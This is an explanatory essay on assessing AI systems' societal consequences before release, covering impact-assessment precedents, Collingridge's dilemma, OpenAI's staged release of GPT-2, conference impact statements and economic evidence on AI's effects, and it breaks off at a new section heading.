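# Assessing the Societal Consequences of AI Systems Before Release

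## What is assessed before an AI system is released, and where did the idea come from?

Pre-release assessment of an AI system is an examination of its likely effects, completed before people outside the developer can use it. Software companies have always tested their products for faults, but this assessment also covers societal consequences, which are effects on groups, institutions and people in general, including people who never use the system. Examples are changed or lost jobs, weaker trust in the news, heavy use of electricity and water, and a shift of power towards a few firms. Developers often publish a system card at release, which reports the tests they ran and the safeguards they added, but what they ought to test for remains unsettled. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, found no official standard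 for which social impacts to evaluate or how.

What a system can do, how widely people use it, and how that use changes society are often confused. A chatbot may be able to write a good school essay, and half the pupils in a country may use it for homework, but their own writing may or may not get worse as a result. Testing the chatbot's essays cannot show how many pupils will use it, and neither that test nor a count of users can show whether pupils learn less.

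### A chatbot before its release

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot to the public. The chatbot uses a model, a very large set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that the company fixed by training on text and that turns a user's words into a reply. The system is the model in a setting of use, together with the website, the standing instructions, the filters and the rules on who may have an account. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. It matters because one model may be used in a homework helper, a complaints line and a tool for screening job applicants, and a developer who has tested only the model has not tested any of those systems.

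The company's engineers will probably start with capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. They give it exam questions, programming tasks or requests to write a fraudulent email, and they score the answers. A high score shows that the model can do the task under test conditions, but it doesn't show whether anyone will use the model that way or what would happen if they did.

Base-level evaluations cover other properties of the model and of its production, again without any particular setting of use. Solaiman and colleagues drew up seven categories after workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government:

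- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance, meaning worse results for some groups than for others
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of preparing data and moderating content

Several of these have nothing to do with what the chatbot writes. To assess the last one, the company would examine the pay and working conditions of the people who labelled its training data, some of whom spend their days looking at violent or abusive material. All seven can be examined before the launch.

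Society-level evaluations cover effects that appear only when a system is in use. The same framework divides these effects into five categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Researchers also use different methods here, such as surveying people's trust in the media several times over a period, or tracking unemployment and the pay for a given skill. These methods require a system to have users, so they cannot be applied to the chatbot before its launch.

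Bias shows how the two levels connect. If the chatbot nearly always makes the engineer a man when asked for stories about engineers, the company can count that next week. Whether employers who use the chatbot to sort applications then hire fewer women is a society-level question. Reuel and colleagues keep bias among the base-level categories, but with the reservation that it depends so much on context that measuring it on the bare model gives only a rough guide. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, similarly notes that people may trust a system more when their friends and colleagues all use it, an effect that no test of the model in isolation would find.

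The effects that most deserve to be called societal consequences are largely ones that nobody can measure in advance. Before release, the company can forecast them, look at similar systems already in use, or run a limited trial. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) proposed a standard template for disclosing risks before deployment. They conceded that existing evaluations are poor at anticipating effects on society, and suggested trial deployments, such as regulatory sandboxes (tests under a regulator's supervision), as one way to improve the forecasts.

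### Degrees of release

Release means making a system available outside the organisation that built it, and it comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen began this way.
- Gradual or staged: the developer lets the system out in steps and studies its effects in between, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
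- Hosted: the public uses the system through a website or app while it runs on the developer's servers. ChatGPT is the familiar case.
- Cloud-based, or through an application programming interface (API): outside programmers send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model. OpenAI first released GPT-3 like this.
- Downloadable: outsiders can copy the weights and run the model themselves, though the developer may hold back other parts, such as the training data.
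- Fully open: weights, data, code and documentation are all public. More than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project built the language model BLOOM on these terms.

The list mixes timing with access: "staged" describes when a model is released, and the other levels describe who can use it and how. A company can stage a release through any of those levels, for instance by hosting a model for a few partners and publishing the weights a year later. Such plans can fail. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before releasing the weights, but they leaked after twelve days.

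Greater openness lets more outsiders audit a system, but it also makes misuse harder to control. The chatbot in the example would be hosted, so the company could monitor how people use it, close accounts, tighten the filters or shut it down. If the company had published the weights instead (an open-weight release), users could remove the filters, and no one could recall the copies. So there seems to be more to settle in an assessment before releasing weights than before opening a website. Solaiman also notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Most of it could not be finished before a launch next month.

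### Commitments, norms and laws

If the company announces that it will test every new version for unequal performance across languages, it is making its own commitment. It sets the terms, judges whether it has kept them, and can drop the commitment. A norm is an expectation that members of a field hold one another to, whether or not a law enforces it. A developer who breaks a norm may lose reputation, staff or customers, but faces no fine for the breach itself. A law binds even developers who never agreed to it, and a regulator or court can penalize those who break it.

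Norms sometimes become law. Principles for the fair handling of personal information circulated in the United States as guidelines in the early 1970s, and Congress wrote them into the Privacy Act of 1974. In other cases, a field is still too divided for its members to hold each other to a norm. Solaiman reports that about half of researchers in natural language processing thought professionals should bear ethical responsibility for later misuse of a system they had released.

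The value of voluntary commitments is disputed. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a Data & Society report on impact assessment for algorithms, uses the sociologist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and bring about consequences. A company that assesses itself against its own promises is both actor and forum. The report grants that such promises have real effects but denies that they amount to accountability. According to the report, an assessment can draw its authority from officially recognised and publicly valued norms as well as from legislation, provided that somebody outside the company has the power to act on those norms.

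### The environmental and technological precedents

These assessments have their legal origin in a US environmental statute, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). In the late 1960s, members of Congress believed that federal agencies were causing much environmental damage, and they wanted to force the agencies to consider it. NEPA therefore requires a "detailed statement" of environmental effects for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". It was the first federal statute to rely on impact statements, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS).

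NEPA requires an agency to examine a project's effects, consider them and publish its findings. An agency that has properly described the damage and the feasible alternatives may still approve the project. The US Supreme Court emphasized this in May 2025, in a case about a planned railway in Utah. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the statute "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews* reported. The Court also held that an agency need not assess separate projects that the proposed one might lead to, according to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). AI developers face a similar but harder boundary problem, because so many of a chatbot's effects come through what other people build with it. An assessment limited to the developer's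 own product would leave out much of the society level.

Technology assessment extended the idea from single projects to whole technologies. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give legislators early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. The office wrote reports for congressional committees, but it issued no permits, and companies could release products without its review.

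Opinions differ on how well these assessments have worked. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that technology assessment and environmental assessment have rarely informed collective decisions in advance, as their founders hoped they would, and have often become mere procedure. Data & Society gives more credit to the lawsuits that followed. Decades of litigation gradually settled what an adequate environmental assessment must contain, and in 2020 a court still found the one for the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate. The two views are compatible, because an impact statement may seldom change the initial decision but still give opponents a document to challenge in court.

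Proposals such as *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) extended impact assessment to algorithms. For public agencies, it proposed a review before an agency acquires an automated decision system, public disclosure, a comment period, a chance to challenge the agency, and periodic renewal. This process would not apply to a private company releasing a chatbot to the public.

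### The parts of an impact assessment

*Assembling Accountability* compares five established kinds of assessment and identifies ten parts they have in common. The five kinds are fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy assessments. Two of the paper's cases, an energy company's plan for gas wells and Facebook's inquiry into its own role in the violence in Myanmar, show how differently people can put those parts together.

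| Part | Gas wells in Wyoming, 2014 | Facebook in Myanmar, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | NEPA and other environmental laws | United Nations principles on business and human rights |
| Trigger | A plan to build on federal land | International pressure on Facebook |
| Timing | Before construction | After the violence |
| Who answers, and to whom | Anadarko Petroleum, to the federal Bureau of Land Management | Facebook, to no outside body with power over it |
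| Assessor | Consultants whom Anadarko hired | Consultants whom Facebook hired |
| Method | Fieldwork on air, soil, water, wildlife and cultural remains; comparison with a smaller project and with no project | Documents, visits, and interviews with staff and about 60 affected people and other stakeholders |
| Public consultation | Open comment period | Interviews, with no duty to consult |
| Public access | Publication by the Bureau | Publication by Facebook's choice |
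| What could follow | Refusal, delay or changes to the plan | Recommendations that Facebook was free to ignore |

Both companies paid their assessors, so payment alone cannot explain the difference between the two cases. Unlike Facebook, Anadarko faced an outside body that could say no.

Assessors look for what they call impacts, which are measurable stand-ins for harms. With a hiring algorithm, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is that a qualified woman does not get the job. The impact described in an assessment can be very different from the harm itself. The consultants' report for Facebook described effects on the rights of "rights holders" and never contained the word "refugee", although more than half a million Rohingya had fled Myanmar.

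Harm can also come from a system that works exactly as its makers intended, which Data & Society calls the specification dilemma. Facial recognition can put a man in jail by misidentifying him, but it can also frighten people away from a demonstration even if it never makes a mistake. An assessor who looks only for errors will miss this second kind of harm, including harm from a chatbot that writes flawless essays.

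The company launching its chatbot next month would have the most trouble with timing and the baseline. An early assessment may miss important features that don't exist yet, but by the final week staff will be reluctant to change them. For the baseline, impact assessors usually compare the world with the project to the world without it. Because people already use other chatbots, the effect of adding one more may look small even when the combined effect of all of them is large.

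### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily steer a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Before the launch, the company could alter almost anything about its chatbot, but knows little about what millions of strangers will do with it. Three years later it may know a good deal, but by then what Collingridge called entrenchment has set in: schools have rewritten their coursework, firms have reorganised their offices and investors are counting on the revenue.

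Collingridge's own response relied less on better prediction than on decisions that are easy to correct. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to favour technologies in which a mistake does little damage before someone finds it, and to keep down what he called the control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. Staged and hosted releases fit that advice fairly well. Publishing the weights fits it badly in one respect, because they cannot be recalled, but better in another, because many independent copies leave the public less dependent on one supplier, and Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones. Hosting does not remove entrenchment either. A company can switch off a chatbot quickly, but that will not restore the jobs or the teaching methods that people gave up because of it.

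Societies have brought some serious technological risks under control, which the dilemma, taken literally, would rule out. The UCLA article gives the examples of air pollution and civil aviation. Even a new kind of engine emits known substances that behave in known ways. Control has proved harder where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, and where the technology is diffuse and hard to define, as the article says AI is. By that reasoning, the dilemma should be a minor problem for some base-level questions, such as the chatbot's electricity use, and a serious one for most society-level questions.

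In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) challenge the dilemma's premises, including the assumption that only knowledge of future effects is useful. They argue that much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, which people can examine and dispute early. If the company is building its chatbot to replace call-centre staff, it can know without a forecast that jobs are at stake, though it would need one to estimate how many.

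## What did AI researchers do about consequences when AI was mainly research?

For most of the 2010s, new AI models were usually released as part of a scientific paper. Researchers trained a model, compared its scores on standard tests with those of earlier models, submitted the results to a conference, and often put the code and weights online so that others could check the work. Shevlane, whose doctoral dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence* drew on 42 interviews with members of the field, wrote that models had a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people treated them as scientific knowledge and not as machines that might do damage. Reviewers asked whether a model performed as claimed and whether the paper cited the right literature, but no one in particular was responsible for asking what strangers might do with the model.

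Between 2018 and 2021, some people in the field tried to assign responsibility for assessing the consequences of AI research. The best-known attempt was OpenAI's handling of the language model GPT-2.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could continue a prompt for a page or so in passable English. It usually needed a few tries to do this well, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the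 model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

The staging came afterwards. OpenAI moved from withholding the model to releasing it in steps only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published the paper and withheld the full model |
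| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector; began sharing the two larger models with partners |
| August | 774 million | Named four research partners; published a technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a stronger detector and ended the staged release |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

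OpenAI used model size as a proxy for risk. It released weaker versions of GPT-2 first so that, if people misused them, it could stop before releasing a stronger one. However, it could not undo any of these releases because the weights were public. In May the company judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest one but much less than the full model, partly because people found it harder to get coherent text from it than from the full model. It also thought that many other groups could already train something as good, so withholding it would achieve little.

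### What OpenAI and its partners learned

The four partners took different questions. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined how well software could recognise the output of fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, meaning versions trained further on a particular kind of text.

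OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers at Cornell judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the model's better articles before the readers saw them. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the model working alone, but the selection fairly imitates the work of a propagandist, who would also throw away bad drafts. Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

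The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that it could then produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology, which was evidence that a motivated group could do the same. OpenAI said in November that it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

Detecting machine-written text turned out to be hard. In August OpenAI estimated that current detectors were accurate in the low to mid-90s per cent, and thought that a detector in real use would need 99.9% or more. The gap matters because people still write most text. If a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds will catch 9,500 of the machine's articles and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in every six flagged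 articles will then be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it will catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI's own detector, published in November, caught about 95% of the full model's output. The company conceded that publishing the detector would also help people evade it, and expected detection to get harder as models grew.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-size model, and some had chosen to withhold theirs. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, also adopted a staged release, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator and pointed out that it was no larger than models already public. In *Addendum*, a student who had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model while trying to copy GPT-2 explained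 the decision not to release it and thanked the people who had debated the question.

### The objections

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision from the first day. Some complained that OpenAI wanted publicity. Journalists had tried the large model before the announcement, but The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quoted a critic who knew of no researcher who had. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

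Others said that OpenAI was obstructing research for little gain in safety. Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), because it slowed researchers down without protecting anyone in the long run. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, thought the risks were still far off and that it was too early to withhold any research.

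In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang argued that the best defence against GPT-2 was to let as many people as possible play with it. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Societies have to restrict access to the bomb because knowing about it does not save anyone from fallout, but a deceptive technology loses much of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done fairly little damage because everybody knows about it. Zhang accepted a short delay before release if OpenAI committed to a date.

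The Gradient also published a rejoinder, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which pointed out that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Another problem with the Photoshop analogy is the social cost of distrust. Readers who learn to distrust all text are harder to fool, but they may also stop believing accurate reports.

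The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, roughly estimated how much protection withholding the model would give. The earlier GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. A model ten times the size would need about 80 for the same month, which would cost some $50,000 to rent, and trial and error might double that. A foreign government that wanted to disrupt an election could therefore build its own GPT-2 for around $100,000, while small groups that might have worked on defences could not afford to. But Howard expected replication to take at least a couple of months, which would give everyone else time to prepare. Howard reached no conclusion in the essay. A few days later, Axios quoted Howard as saying that OpenAI had done the right thing but had communicated it badly.

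OpenAI had already acknowledged in its February announcement that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, responded to the charge of exaggeration by saying that the designers of Twitter and Facebook had never considered that they might be changing public debate in a democracy. In its later report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI recommended more coordination between laboratories over what to publish.

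### What a single trial could establish

The critics were right that others would replicate GPT-2 quickly, but they seem to have been too pessimistic about how soon the replicators would publish. Six months after the announcement, several organisations had the means to publish an equivalent model and none had done so, although no law prevented them. The experiment's most useful finding was probably that a norm against immediate publication could hold for a few months among a small number of laboratories that talked to each other. The norm didn't hold for much longer, as larger models were public by November. OpenAI said it was completing its original plan partly to give the field a full test case.

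The experiment could not show whether the delay prevented any harm, because there was no second GPT-2, released all at once, to compare with the first. Misuse may have been rare because people had time to prepare, or because GPT-2 wrote too unreliably to be worth misusing. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation when it said that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more coherent. It also admitted that it could not know of every threat.

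Nearly all the findings concerned what the model could do. Cornell's surveys came closest to measuring an effect on people, but finding an article credible does not necessarily change a reader's opinion or vote. No partner reported a change in anyone's trust in the news, and probably none could have, because only a few researchers had the full model at that point.

Another weakness was that the company had not said in advance what result would stop the next release, only that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million model might change its plans. In November it took the small rise in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to go ahead. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one can approve many small increases that add up to a large one, even though no single increase seems alarming.

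A large survey of the field, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), described GPT-2's staged release as an attempt to allow time for testing, for preparation and for society to adapt. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. If the developer chooses, outside auditors depend on its goodwill, and people may suspect the auditors of keeping quiet about bad results for fear of losing access.

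### Impact statements at conferences

OpenAI's experiment concerned one model, but other researchers wanted a rule for every paper. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018), Brent Hecht and colleagues at the ACM Future of Computing Academy complained that computer scientists described the benefits of their work and left out the harms. Because peer reviewers already decide which papers the field will see, they proposed that reviewers require authors to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative" (quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020).

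In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Reviewers could refer a paper to a separate group of ethics experts. The instructions lacked detail and were partly contradictory. NeurIPS told authors in one place that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds, and in another that it would not reject any paper solely because of its impact statement. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

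Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", and the share was 25% in theory and 2% in applications. The average statement contained 4.6 words for positive things and 3.6 for negative things, and words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by two to one. This count is a crude proxy, as Ashurst and colleagues say, because an author who mentions a use in hospitals may mean it as a benefit without using any of the listed words.

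*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts what authors wrote in a random sample of 300 statements into themes. The most common was efficiency, in 30% of statements, and authors often treated it as good in itself without saying who would gain. Bias appeared in 24%, robustness in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs and the media in about 6% each. Authors therefore wrote much more about properties they could measure on a model in the laboratory than about changes in society. They sometimes recommended precautions without saying who should take them. When they did name someone, they often chose people nearer to deployment, such as practitioners and companies, though some named researchers or policymakers.

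The rule gave authors little reason to do better, because no one set a standard of quality and a frank account of harms could only hurt a paper's chances. In a small survey that both studies cite, most respondents had spent less than two hours on the statement. The timing was also poor, since authors seem to have written it after finishing the research. Yet a few took it seriously. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. Three quarters of theorists also wrote something, even though they could have declined.

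NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. The organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. On the checklist, authors state, among other things, whether they have discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They no longer had to list benefits, which may have been an improvement, but discussion of harm now had to share space with other material. The 2020 statement had not counted towards the page limit, whereas in 2021 authors got one extra page to use as they liked.

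Other venues followed NeurIPS. The computer vision conference CVPR adapted its guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss societal consequences, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). Ethics review occasionally affected decisions on papers. In 2021, NeurIPS made several acceptances conditional and rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

### Review before the money arrives

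Funders review a project before it begins, when its design is much easier to change than when it reaches a conference, nearly finished. Public funders had asked about impact for years, but mostly about benefits. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges proposals on "broader impacts" as well as intellectual merit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that such criteria tend to emphasize public benefit and the needs of society, so applicants have little incentive to bring up risks. Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some NeurIPS authors wrote such positive impact statements because they were used to grant applications.

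Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in *ESR* (2021), made reflection on a project's risks part of obtaining a grant for AI research. A panel from several disciplines across the campus gave researchers feedback on the ethical and social aspects of their proposals, early enough for them to change the work. By 2021 the organisers were considering extending the scheme to fields such as bioengineering and sustainability.

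Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because the panel has to judge a project before anyone knows what it will produce. The panel also has influence only over people who need the grant. A company that pays for its own research never comes before such a panel, and by 2020 companies were already training some of the largest models.

### Papers and models for other researchers

These measures differed in who applied them and when, but they were based on much the same view of how harm happens. Researchers would release a paper, or a model for other researchers to study and build on, and someone else would have to turn it into a product or a weapon before it affected the public. The researcher's duty was to warn that person or, in a few cases, to make it harder for them to do so.

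When OpenAI first announced GPT-2, the four uses it feared were all deliberate abuses by strangers. It listed writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents among the expected benefits, without suggesting that these might harm society even when people used them as intended. The NeurIPS authors who left precautions to practitioners reasoned similarly.

For much of the research of the time, this was reasonable. Many people may build on a proof about optimisation algorithms before it affects anyone, and its author may be no better than the reader at predicting how it will be used. This reasoning applies less well when the developer also supplies the system. GPT-3 was a borderline case in 2020. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" presented it as research and included the longest impact statement at NeurIPS, while OpenAI offered the model to outside programmers through an API and could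 decide who used it and for what. OpenAI therefore had more control over harm and more information about use than a paper's author has, and it is difficult to argue that its duties ended with a warning.

### What remains in 2026

The conference rules have survived best. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences, still use some mix of ethics statements, checklists and flags that let reviewers mark papers for ethical concerns. At ICLR, the number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026 (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, 2026). Part of the rise may be due to the conference's growth.

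Nishi and colleagues also tested whether flagging a paper changes the research. They searched for later versions of flagged papers that had been rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, and found 446. They then compared the two versions of the parts the reviewer had objected to. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant. In another 153 they had mainly reworded the paper, such as by adding a paragraph on limitations. In only 76, or 17%, had they changed their methods or procedures, such as by removing personal identifiers, adding safety tests or restricting access to data.

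The fuller review histories of 25 of these papers suggest that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. Their motives are largely a guess, because only three of the 25 authors the team approached agreed to an interview. The 17% figure may also understate the flags' influence, since the sample leaves out accepted papers and projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and some flags may have been mistaken. Still, this is the best available evidence on a question that the studies of the 2020 statements had to leave open, and it suggests that review at the end of a project mostly changes the write-up. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to review ethics before the experiments are done and to make authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

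GPT-2's release had its lasting influence outside the conferences. When Solaiman reviewed staged release in 2023, it still had both critics and supporters, and there was no agreed length for the stages. Developers still give some users access before others, now sometimes because a government has asked them to. With the full GPT-2, OpenAI published a model card, a short account of the model's known problems, including biases its staff had found when testing how it treated gender, race and religion. Today's system cards serve a similar purpose but are much longer, and they cover products with a very different public.

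## What would show that AI has large social effects, and do use and economic data show it?

Most researchers who wrote impact statements in 2020 expected AI to reach the public through products made by others. By 2026, the developers of the leading models were supplying the public directly on a very large scale. Widespread use alone doesn't show that AI has a large effect on society, because people can use a product a lot without it changing much. Finding out whether the effect is large requires tests that could show that it isn't.

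### Five tests

- Reach: how many people and organisations use the technology, and how often? AI would fail if most people tried it once and stopped.
- Dependence: what would people lose if somebody withdrew it? The loss is small if they could return to older methods within a week at little cost.
- Measured causal effect: has anyone compared people or firms that had the technology with similar ones that did not, and found a difference in something that matters? A good comparison can also find nothing.
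- Effects on non-users: has the technology changed life for people who never touch it? Cars pass because of their exhaust and the pedestrians they kill, whereas most video games fail.
- Persistence: does the change last once the novelty has worn off and people have had time to adapt?

A technology can pass some of these tests and fail others. Leaded petrol reached nearly every driver and harmed people who had no car, yet drivers lost little when governments banned it. Few people have pacemakers, but those who do depend on them completely.

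The tests overlap with the criteria for a general-purpose technology, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. A general-purpose technology spreads through many industries, keeps improving, and makes further invention worthwhile in the industries that adopt it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a 2026 review by US Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues judged that AI appears to meet all three criteria. Adoption is high and growing, the core models are improving quickly, and firms are inventing related products such as coding assistants and new chips.

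Spreading through many industries is a form of reach. Follow-on invention tends to create dependence, since a firm that has rebuilt its work around a technology cannot easily give it up. Continued improvement matches none of the five tests because it is a property of the technology, not of society. None of the economists' criteria concerns people who don't use the technology. So a technology can be general-purpose before it has changed much. Electricity was in that position for decades, until factory owners stopped copying the layout of steam-driven plants and gave each machine its own motor. Similarly, Carollo and colleagues think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they find only small ones so far.

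Benchmark scores, a model's results on a fixed set of problems, pass none of the five tests on their own, because they would be the same if nobody used the model.

Investment does not show that AI has large social effects either. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated in *Financing the AI Buildout* that data centre projects in the United States will require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. At 3.6% of GDP a year, this would be a larger share than the canal, railway or highway booms took. Such spending shows what companies and their lenders expect from AI. Telecommunications firms also expected a great deal in the late 1990s, and much of the fibre they laid sat unused for years. Construction can affect people who have no interest in AI, for instance by raising the price of electricity, but showing this requires measuring the change in price rather than the sum invested.

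### What a "user" is

OpenAI said in September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

The industry usually counts an account as a weekly user if it was active at least once during the week. Someone who asked for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who used the system for forty hours. A monthly count is easier to raise than a weekly one. If 300 million people used an app every day and another 700 million used it once a month, it would have a billion monthly users but fewer than half a billion weekly ones. The sum of OpenAI's and Google's figures, 2.2 billion, is not the number of people using their products, because many people use both and some have several accounts.

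The counts also omit some people affected by AI. Google's figure covers the Gemini app, so it presumably leaves out people who encounter the same models in its search engine. A job applicant is not a user of the AI system that ranks their CV, although it may matter more to them than to the recruiter who pays for it.

Even allowing generously for duplicate accounts, roughly one person in eight or ten uses OpenAI's products in a given week. Business use seems less intensive. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly among firms too, but that most firms were not using AI very intensively, or at all.

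### Effects on GDP

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman, a former chairman of the US Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how different the American economy would be without the data centre boom. Furman simulated that economy with FRB/US, a model of 284 equations that the Federal Reserve's staff have used for forecasting since 1996.

The simulation starts with the amount by which spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 this extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, which do not count towards American GDP. About one percentage point therefore goes abroad, and the final gain in the model is about 0.3% of GDP. AI has also pushed up share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more. With that extra spending included, GDP is about 0.6% higher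 and the unemployment rate about 0.3 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been.

Furman warns that this result comes from one model, and that the true import share could be higher, which would make the effect even smaller. A more basic limitation for judging social effects is that the estimate covers only demand from building data centres and owning shares in AI companies, so it would be much the same if the data centres were never used.

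Any gain from using AI should appear in productivity. Furman believes that a small increase has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves it out of the estimate. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares this with a stricter measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, total factor productivity adjusted for utilisation. That measure, which counts only the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of more labour, more equipment and harder use of both, rose by 0.07%. Carollo and colleagues think that the recent improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

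I would not take 0.07% as proof that AI does nothing for productivity.

One year of noisy data is weak evidence, and firms often spend money on reorganising before a new technology pays off. GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services. A pupil who gets help from a free chatbot instead of a paid tutor lowers GDP slightly, even if the help is just as good. Economists have misjudged the effects of new technology before. In 1998, Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine. Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way at the time.

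### More code, somewhat more software

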